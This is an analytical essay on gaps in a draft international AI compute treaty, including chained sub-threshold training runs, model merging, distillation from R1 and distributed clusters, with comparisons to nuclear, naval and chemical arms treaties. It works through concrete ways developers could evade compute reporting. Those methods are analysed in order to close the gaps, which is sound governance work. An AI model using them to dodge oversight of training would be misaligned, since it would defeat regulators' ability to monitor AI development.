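Ten planned stages might still count as one "computational process", because the definition doesn't specify how long a process can last. The institute's overview also supports this reading, since it describes the treaty as restricting "total training FLOP". But the draft has an explicit rule against dividing chips and no matching rule for dividing training, which makes this reading harder to support.

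Inspectors would probably notice the chain, because each of the ten runs is above 10^22 FLOP and needs approval. Either country's inspectors could stop the company by refusing approval, but the draft doesn't require them to, and it doesn't specify how much accumulated training is too much.

A laboratory would avoid inspection altogether by splitting its training into a chain of runs below 10^22 FLOP. Twelve runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP total 1.08 × 10^23, more than the draft allows in one post-training run. On 16 H100s, each run would take less than a week and the whole chain about 79 days. Doing this training without a break would be a violation serious enough to trigger the presumption about superintelligence, but a laboratory that saved the model and restarted after each run could claim that it didn't have to report any of them.

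Models created after the treaty begins raise the same problem on a smaller scale. A developer could pre-train one with 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP and then do two approved post-training runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each. The model's lineage compute would be 1.13 × 10^24 FLOP, above the general limit, even though each run was lawful.

### Averaging and distillation

Averaging two models in fixed proportions probably isn't a training run under the draft treaty, because it doesn't search for better parameters or learn from anything. Sakana AI's evolutionary search probably is one, because it tested many candidates and kept the best. But the classification hardly matters for that search, which used only about 6 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the amount that requires a report.

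The training behind the merged parameters matters more. Suppose twelve laboratories each train the same published model in a different subject, using 9 × 10^21 FLOP apiece, and somebody averages the results. The merged model combines 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP of new training. None of the runs needed approval, and the draft does not add them together to check the merged model against a limit.

Distillation from an older open model would probably go unreported too. Anyone can download R1 and run it to write training examples, and the draft allows people to run existing models. Fine-tuning the largest of R1's six students took about 5.4 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly half the reporting threshold of 10^22. Sixteen H100s could do that in four days. Writing the examples took at most another 6 × 10^21 FLOP. The draft's definition of training doesn't seem to cover this step, but even if it did, only the largest student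 could exceed the threshold.

Under the draft, developing a new skill in an old model would therefore be much harder than copying that skill afterwards. R1's training might have been illegal, but all six distillations would have been legal and invisible to inspectors. This is a reasonable compromise if the teacher is harmless, but a serious gap if the teacher has a dangerous skill that its owner had kept behind safeguards.

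The technical body could leave distillation off the list of approved techniques, but the list applies only to runs above 10^22 FLOP, so it wouldn't restrict smaller distillation runs.

### Prompting and tools

Better prompts, longer reasoning and software that connects a model to tools don't change the model's parameters, so they fall outside the draft's definition of a training run. It is less clear whether research on these methods would be legal. The draft defines "methods used to create frontier models" and excludes methods that don't change parameters, "such as prompting", but its later articles don't seem to use the defined term. The term is used in a companion version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That version restricts work to improve the defined methods, so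 research on prompting would remain unrestricted.

The November draft instead restricts improvements to "methods for training general-purpose AI systems". Prompting isn't training in the ordinary sense, so it seems to be unrestricted here too. Yet the commentary says the ban would need to cover advances in the algorithms used to run models. The text is narrower than its apparent aim, though the technical body could expand the list of restricted research later.

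Scher and colleagues want the body to track prompting methods, because a new method might make an old model perform much better on a critical test. But the article on testing applies to models produced by declared training after the treaty starts. It gives the body no clear power to demand tests of the older models that better prompts would improve.

An earlier draft treaty regulates AI systems instead of training runs. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also sets a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, with regulation starting at 10^21, and bases both on "the compute required to develop" a system. Successive runs would probably add up, since they all help to develop the same system, and a lawyer might argue that a teacher model's training counts too. But the text doesn't define a training run or mention fine-tuning, so the parties would have to settle these questions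 later. It also bars states from allowing the possession and use of systems above the ceiling, whereas MIRI's draft lets people keep using old ones. Miotti counts only 32-bit operations, although developers now do much of their training in formats with fewer bits. MIRI's draft covers those formats by counting either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Both drafts allow the thresholds to be lowered as methods improve, and Miotti's names new prompting techniques as one reason for its yearly reviews.

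### Replies from the authors' commentary

Scher and colleagues don't discuss these cases, but their commentary suggests several replies. The most important is that the treaty would stop anyone from training new large teacher models, so later student models would have no stronger model to copy.

How reassuring this is depends on when the treaty starts. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence. The longer states wait, the stronger the teacher models left in circulation will be. Barnett, one of the draft's four authors, warned in August 2026 that companies' models could soon be catastrophically dangerous, including models that are safe as they are but could be modified into dangerous ones. By that standard, a model is too risky to publish if a few weeks of unmonitored training would make it dangerous.

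The draft treaty also limits research. These limits would probably cover a new form of distillation that greatly reduced the compute needed for a general-purpose model, or a technique designed to split training into pieces below the threshold. But they don't remove methods that people already know. DeepSeek published its recipe for distilling R1 into student models, and using it again isn't research in any ordinary sense.

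If delay would create a security risk, the draft treaty allows the head of the technical body to change the compute thresholds, the cluster limit or the boundaries of restricted research immediately, for up to thirty days. The Executive Council must then approve the change. This is an advantage over a treaty that parliaments must ratify again for each change.

Lowering the thresholds would be a burdensome way to deal with distillation, though. A reporting threshold of 10^21 FLOP would cover the three largest models distilled from R1 and miss the other three. At the speed assumed in the paper, a single H100 can perform 10^21 operations in twelve days, so inspectors would have to monitor individual chips.

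Changing the numbers also wouldn't stop chains of small runs, because the count would still restart with each run. The treaty would have to count together all the training in a model's lineage since the treaty began. The technical body can propose new technical definitions without a formal amendment, so this change should be possible if neither the United States nor China objects. But somebody would have to record the small runs that the draft leaves unreported.

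### Distributed training and small clusters

The draft deals with developers who spread one training run over several sites mainly through its rules on clusters. Chips count as a single cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines are faster than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they "are networked to perform workloads together". Ordinary home connections are too slow to meet the second condition, but the third applies at any speed. Ten sites with 16 H100s each would therefore count as one cluster of 160 if they trained a model together over the internet.

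Such a cluster could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 73 days if distance didn't slow it down. It would be illegal, but the authors admit it might be hard to find. They think intelligence services could probably locate clusters of 10,000 chips, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

It is less clear how the draft would apply to sites that hardly communicate. Laboratories that train separate copies of a model and exchange them once, at the end, are merging models. This is close to distributed training, but the laboratories might not count as "networked". The draft would treat them as a cluster if they exchanged updates every hour, but perhaps as unrelated laboratories if they did so once a month.

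Barnett's August paper examines how this part of the treaty might fail. He notes that leading companies and smaller groups continue to publish research on efficient distributed training. If this research advanced far enough, states could cap the memory in unmonitored clusters, since large models need a lot of it, or reduce the number of chips people can own without monitoring. Internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of traffic, though a competent adversary might disguise them. Otherwise, intelligence agencies would have to do the searching. Most of these measures would make the treaty more intrusive, and none would be certain to work.

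### How the thresholds would erode

Progress in training methods is a more basic threat. Scher and colleagues assume that these methods improve threefold a year, the slowest of the rates Barnett cites, and point out that the smallest cluster that inspectors must watch would shrink just as fast. It would fall from 16 H100s to a single chip in about two and a half years.

MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most home computers, so home computers would come within range one to two years after that. At the fastest rate Barnett cites, sixtyfold a year, inspectors would have to watch single H100s after only eight months. Scher and colleagues don't know whether anyone could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

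Their treaty therefore depends heavily on its research limits. Barnett thinks states would probably need some research limits to hold AI progress back for more than a few months. The drafters have some hope because few people are involved. They estimate that the leading companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview these people regularly and keep track of where they work.

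Barnett describes several ways this could fail. Researchers could move to countries that don't cooperate. A state could hide a programme in a classified facility, and a state without one might be unable to prove it. If AI systems learned to do the research themselves, keeping track of human researchers would achieve much less. He considers failed research limits and advances in distributed training difficult to reverse, and progress in training methods almost impossible to reverse, because people can't unlearn a better method.

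Barnett concludes that governments should act early, especially since nobody can say in advance where the point of no return lies. A sceptic could use the same evidence to argue against the treaty, because if the research limits fail, states would be paying for a worldwide inspection system that might lose much of its value within a few years. The disagreement is largely about whether governments can suppress useful knowledge that thousands of people want. Barnett supports the treaty, so his account of how it could fail is a useful concession, but he can't test whether the research limits would work.

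### Cost, intrusion and sovereignty

Scher and colleagues acknowledge many of their plan's drawbacks. The world would give up benefits from better AI, the United States would lose its technical lead, and companies and financial markets would suffer. They also say that research bans are normally a bad idea. But they argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies accepting these drawbacks, and that people could still use existing models.

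This argument works best for someone who shares the institute's view of the danger. A person who expects superintelligence to be manageable, or very distant, would give up a great deal for little benefit. Developers of derived models would also lose more than the phrase "large-scale training" suggests. A company with no interest in superintelligence that wanted to improve an old open model's programming ability would still have to keep each training run below 10^23 FLOP or seek an exception.

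The inspections would be unusually intrusive. A French or Japanese company would need approval from American and Chinese officials for a training run of just over 10^22 FLOP. The technical body must pass everything it learns to both governments and "does not filter or withhold information." Inspectors can't take data from a training site, but they can learn from what they see. The companion draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is more careful, because its agency keeps the details of declared runs to itself unless it finds a violation. If the agency doesn't respond within thirty days, the run can usually go ahead.

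Scher and colleagues reply that the two powers won't trust an agency's word and will insist on seeing the evidence themselves. They accept that governments could misuse the monitoring of chips and researchers to control their own citizens. They think an uncontrolled race poses a greater danger of this kind, because a handful of people might control a superintelligence.

Most states would also have little say in the rules. The United States and China could amend the treaty by agreeing between themselves, while other members could only make recommendations. A state that left would have to give up its large clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. Other states could still attack its facilities if they found evidence that it was building superintelligence. The institute says that this arrangement reflects who leads in AI, and that a small council can act quickly and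 could admit more members. It also expects access to chips to attract other states. The companion draft has a council of 15 members, ten of them elected, which would probably be slower but easier for other countries to accept.

Both members of the small council must agree to a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspicious site, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. In the companion draft, a majority of the 15 could order one. The November draft relies on American and Chinese intelligence services to compensate. They might well detect a large hidden data centre, but they are much less likely to detect a 16-chip cluster that trains an old model for a week at a time.

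Barnett accepts that major powers might refuse intrusive inspections altogether, particularly at military sites. Satellite images and records of electricity use and chip sales could replace some inspections. He thinks countries that refuse could change their minds, and notes that the United States and the Soviet Union allowed invasive checks of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

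## Arms treaties that counted divided, modified and related weapons

Long before anyone proposed limits on AI training, the negotiators of three arms agreements had to decide what counts as one weapon. The agreements limited nuclear explosions, warships and poisons, all physical things that other states could measure. A training run leaves much weaker evidence, so an AI treaty can borrow the wording of these agreements more easily than their verification methods.

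### When several explosions count as one

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit each underground nuclear weapon test to 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tons of TNT. Their *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, usually called the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, did not cover explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions For Peaceful Purposes* notes that peaceful devices and weapons use essentially the same technology, so a state could have tested a warhead above the limit and claimed it was for excavation. A 1976 White House paper, *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, says that the first treaty would have been incomplete without a second.

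The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty set the same limit for peaceful explosions as the Threshold Test Ban Treaty set for weapon tests. An explosion at a declared test site counted as a weapon test and one anywhere else came under the peaceful treaty, whatever its purpose, so a state gained nothing by relabeling an explosion. Executive Order 14110, by contrast, set a separate, lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, which a developer could avoid by changing the mix of data.

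The *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (1976) defines a "group explosion" because engineers might want to set off several charges almost at once. Two or more explosions form a group if each follows the previous one within five seconds and all the explosion points can be connected by straight lines, each joining two points and no longer than 40 kilometres. A group's total yield may exceed 150 kilotons only if the other side can identify and measure each explosion, and it may never exceed 1,500 kilotons. The examples below assume that every explosion is 100 kilotons.

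| Explosions | One group? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two, 3 seconds and 30 km apart | Yes, 200 kilotons | Allowed with extra checks |
| Two, 8 seconds and 30 km apart | No | Both allowed |
| Two, 3 seconds and 70 km apart | No | Both allowed |
| Three in a line, 3 seconds and 35 km apart | Yes, 300 kilotons | Allowed with extra checks |
| Sixteen, 3 seconds and 1 km apart | Yes, 1,600 kilotons | Forbidden |

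The outer two explosions in the line of three are 70 kilometres apart, too far to form a group on their own, but the middle one links them. A long chain of explosions, each close enough to the next, can therefore count as one large event. The EU's one-third rule doesn't link successive modifications in this way, so three companies can modify a model in turn without any of them becoming responsible for the total.

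An AI treaty can copy this definition only in part, because it was written to prevent a different kind of evasion. A briefing paper in *Telegram 95986 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* describes a group as explosions so close together that distant seismic stations can't reliably separate them. The negotiators feared that a state would hide one explosion above 150 kilotons among several smaller ones. They had less reason to worry about a state splitting a large test into small ones, because ten small explosions don't show a designer how one very large warhead performs. Splitting is a greater concern for an AI treaty, because a series of training runs that each continue from the last can produce much the same model as one long run.

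Inherited parameters, which lineage compute follows, are a better basis for grouping training runs than a time limit, such as counting all training on a model within a year as one run. A time limit suits explosions because distant stations can tell apart two that are eight seconds apart, so the pause removes the reason for grouping them. A laboratory that saves its model and waits thirteen months can resume training from the same parameters, so a one-year limit would only delay it.

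### Measuring the explosions in a group

The original *Protocol to the Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* required more checks as the planned yield rose. A state had to announce the purpose, place, date and total yield of every explosion in advance. Above 50 kilotons, it also had to give the number of charges, the yield of each and the intervals between them. Above 150 kilotons, observers from the other side could measure each explosion in a group with equipment that tracked the shock wave close to the charge. Above 500 kilotons, they could add a local network of seismic stations to detect any undeclared explosion hidden by the declared ones. According to the briefing paper, the Soviet Union had never before agreed to observers on its territory.

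A later protocol, in force from December 1990, lowered these levels so that inspectors could measure explosions above 50 kilotons and use the seismic network for groups above 150 kilotons. A state setting off a group of explosions also had to arrange the charges so that no explosion spoiled the measurement of another. An AI treaty could adopt a similar duty, allowing training in stages only if the developer keeps a record that lets inspectors count each stage.

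The 1976 protocol also dealt with mistrust of the inspectors' instruments. The inspectors had to deliver two sealed sets of measuring equipment. The host chose one for the explosion and could keep the other for up to 30 days afterwards, presumably to look for anything that might collect secrets. Each set in use made two recordings, and the inspectors took home one of the recording units, chosen at random. Companies would have similar fears about foreign equipment in a data centre, so this procedure may be worth copying.

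Neither country seems to have carried out a peaceful nuclear explosion since the treaty came into force, so nobody has tried these rules on a real group of explosions. But even without inspectors, other countries could have recorded the shock and compared it with the declaration. Training produces no such signal. Electricity use may show that chips were busy, but not which model they trained or whether training started from existing parameters.

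### Rebuilding old battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had to cover modified ships, because navies could greatly improve old ships without replacing them. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit capital ships, the largest gun-armed warships. The text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) applies the term to new warships, other than aircraft carriers, that displace more than 10,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 8 inches.

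The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty limited each new capital ship to 35,000 tons. It also limited the total tonnage of each country's replacement capital ships to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. A navy therefore couldn't get around the fleet limit by building more, smaller battleships.

The treaty let navies rebuild the old ships they kept only to defend them against aircraft and submarines, and only if the work added no more than 3,000 tons to each ship. A navy could thicken the decks or fit bulges, which are extra compartments along the hull that absorb the blast of a torpedo. It generally could not change the side armour, or the calibre, number or general type of mounting of the main guns. Exceptions let France and Italy fit larger guns and more armour, and let Britain finish work it had begun on the *Renown*.

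The allowance was a fixed 3,000 tons, unlike the EU's one-third fraction. It came to about 9% of the 32,600-ton *Maryland* and 14% of the 21,825-ton *Utah*. It covered all of a ship's refits together, so a navy didn't get another 3,000 tons for each one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty instead limits each post-training run, and on a plain reading the count starts again with every run.

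Small allowances can add up across a fleet. The United States was to keep 18 capital ships, so its total allowance was 54,000 tons, more than the weight of one and a half new battleships. This was tolerable because no one could build another battleship out of the added bulges and deck armour, whereas someone can merge several modified models into one.

### The dispute over gun elevation

The rebuilding clause didn't mention elevation, the angle to which a gun could rise. A gun that points higher can shoot further, even if its calibre and the ship's weight stay the same. Captain Schofield (1923), in *Some Effects of the Washington Conference on American Naval Strategy*, told army officers that low elevation limited the guns of 13 American ships to about 20,000 yards. By then, aircraft could direct fire beyond 30,000 yards.

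Britain's ambassador argued in March 1923, Reuters reported, that raising the guns' elevation was a major alteration and therefore prohibited. By July 1924, Britain was also putting this view to Japan, according to Hansard (1924). The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, thought the change was minor and lawful, and Japan agreed, as the Press Association's *Divergent Opinion* reported in January 1925. Hughes admitted that the change might restart naval competition.

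President Coolidge (1925), in *Excerpts of the President's News Conference*, opposed the work regardless of whether "a technical construction of the treaty" allowed it. He thought limits on arms depended on public support, and that using every permitted advantage would weaken that support. The cost was only $8 million over several years.

Reasoning training and better prompting pose a similar problem, because they can improve a model greatly while adding little or nothing to its training compute. The naval negotiators at least had a list of features that nobody was allowed to change. A similar list for AI would be hard to write, because changing almost any part of a model can affect what it can do. Coolidge's restraint is only weak evidence that states would hold back in a contest over AI, since he expected the ships to become obsolete soon anyway.

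### What the tonnage left out

The treaty measured "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with its crew, weapons and stores but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. *Treaty Cruiser*, a history of the warships built under these limits, explains that excluding fuel and water avoided penalising Britain and the United States, whose ships had to travel long distances. The definition also understated ships' weight at sea. The Naval Historical Center's *U.S. AirPlane Carriers No. 1 & 2* (1922) describes an early plan for turning two unfinished American battle cruisers into aircraft carriers. Each would have a normal displacement of 38,830 tons but only 33,000 under the treaty definition, the treaty's maximum for such a ship. Compute thresholds also require a choice about what to count. The EU, for example, leaves the computation that trained a teacher model out of the total for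 the distilled model.

The treaty provided for no inspectors. Governments had to tell each other the displacement of each new capital ship or carrier, together with its length, width and draught, which is how deep it sits in the water. These figures allow a rough check, because a floating ship displaces its own weight:

weight in tons ≈ length × width × draught × k / 35

The measurements are in feet, 35 is roughly the number of cubic feet of seawater in a ton, and k allows for the hull filling only part of a box with the same dimensions. For a battleship 700 feet long and 106 feet wide, with k at 0.55, a draught of 30 feet gives about 35,000 tons and a draught of 32 feet gives about 37,300. A foreign observer in port could notice the two-foot difference, though extra fuel might account for part of it.

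An outsider can't do this with a finished model. Its parameters show its size but not how many tokens the developer trained it on, and the tests of descent described earlier don't measure that either.

Another difference between warships and models is that models can be copied. The treaty forbade its members to transfer warships to foreign navies, and set out how to scrap surplus ships, beginning with the removal of guns, ammunition and other equipment. A navy that sold a ship no longer had it, and scrapping a ship left a wreck as evidence. But a company can give away a model and still keep it, and deleting one copy doesn't prove that no others exist.

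### Cruisers below the limit

The treaty did not class warships of up to 10,000 tons with guns of up to 8 inches as capital ships. It limited the size of each one but not how many a navy could build. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) argues that the conference in effect created the 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns. Several navies had been building light cruisers with 6-inch guns. Once the treaty allowed larger ships, a navy that built smaller cruisers risked being outgunned, and according to *Treaty Cruisers* the upper limit became a lower limit too.

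The treaty probably wasn't the only cause. The permitted size was close to that of Britain's existing *Hawkins* class, so cruisers were already growing before the conference. But the limit gave every navy the same target, and the competition it encouraged led to further talks in 1927 and 1930. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, signed in London in 1930, set total tonnages for American, British and Japanese cruisers. It also closed a smaller gap by defining an aircraft carrier as such "whatever its displacement", where the Washington definition had covered only ships above 10,000 tons.

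AI developers could respond to a threshold in a similar way, by training many models just below it and making each as capable as possible. Naval negotiators dealt with the problem by limiting each country's total cruiser tonnage, but a total would suit AI poorly because harmless models would count towards it too. Cruisers were also expensive and slow to build, which gave other governments eight years to see the problem and negotiate. Developers can make hundreds of models from one base model in a week.

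### Chemical families and mixtures

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has to cover substances that chemists can vary almost endlessly. It lists chemicals in three schedules, and the strictest rules apply to Schedule 1, which includes nerve agents. Many entries describe a family instead of a single compound. The entry that includes sarin, for example, fixes the core of the molecule and allows certain parts to vary. It covers thousands of possible compounds, so a chemist can't escape the list by switching to another member of the family.

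The Chemical Weapons Convention limits each country to a total of one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents, at any time for permitted purposes such as medical research. The limit applies to the country's combined stock, so dividing it among several laboratories makes no difference. Counting the total works because each gram of nerve agent adds to the danger, whereas an extra harmless AI model does not.

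Mixtures need another rule, because ordinary industrial products can contain traces of a listed chemical. For Schedule 2, which covers less restricted chemicals, the convention generally exempts mixtures with low concentrations from declaration, unless the total weight of the chemical and the ease of recovering it would pose a risk. In 2009 its members set percentage limits for the more dangerous part of the schedule. They exempted mixtures containing 1% or less, and those containing up to 10% if the yearly amount stayed below a set weight.

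The original test is more useful for distilled and merged models because it doesn't rely on the share alone. DeepSeek's reasoning examples were a tiny fraction of the text used to train the models distilled from R1, yet they changed what those models could do. A chemical at such a low concentration would usually matter much less. Chemists can also determine how much of a substance a mixture contains, but no known test can measure how much a teacher model contributed to its student.

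### The definition by purpose

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention covers any toxic chemical, or ingredient for making one, unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. This applies whether or not the chemical is on the convention's schedules. Chlorine is on none of them, and water companies use it legally, but it becomes a chemical weapon when someone fills a bomb with it. The schedules mainly determine which chemicals states must declare and inspectors must check.

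This division mattered after attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent in 2018. Using it as a weapon was already illegal under the purpose definition. But Novichok agents had a different arrangement of atoms from the families in Schedule 1, so a laboratory could have made them without the declarations and routine inspections that apply to sarin. In November 2019 the members added four entries covering Novichok agents and another group of nerve agents. The change, the first addition to the schedules, took effect in June 2020, 23 years after the convention came into force. This suggests that treaty members can be slow to update a list for new chemistry, even when a broader definition also applies.

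Inspectors visit declared plants, compare records with equipment and can take samples for analysis. Any member can also request a short-notice inspection elsewhere in another member's territory, and the convention's executive council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No member seems to have made such a request. The draft AI treaty would let either the United States or China block such an inspection.

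An AI treaty could use a compute threshold where the Chemical Weapons Convention uses lists of chemicals, and add a clause covering any model developed for a prohibited purpose. The clause would reach a small model distilled to help with weapons design, even if its developer used very little compute. It would be harder to apply than the convention's Article II because the number of copies of a model doesn't indicate their purpose. Tonnes of a toxic chemical in a small medical laboratory would be suspicious, but one copy of a model can serve a hospital or a weapons programme, and its owner can make more copies in minutes.

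Article II also covers toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin or of their method of production", so an inspector who finds sarin doesn't need to know how it was made. A compute threshold depends on how a model was trained, so an inspector who finds only the finished model still needs to know how much compute was used to train it.
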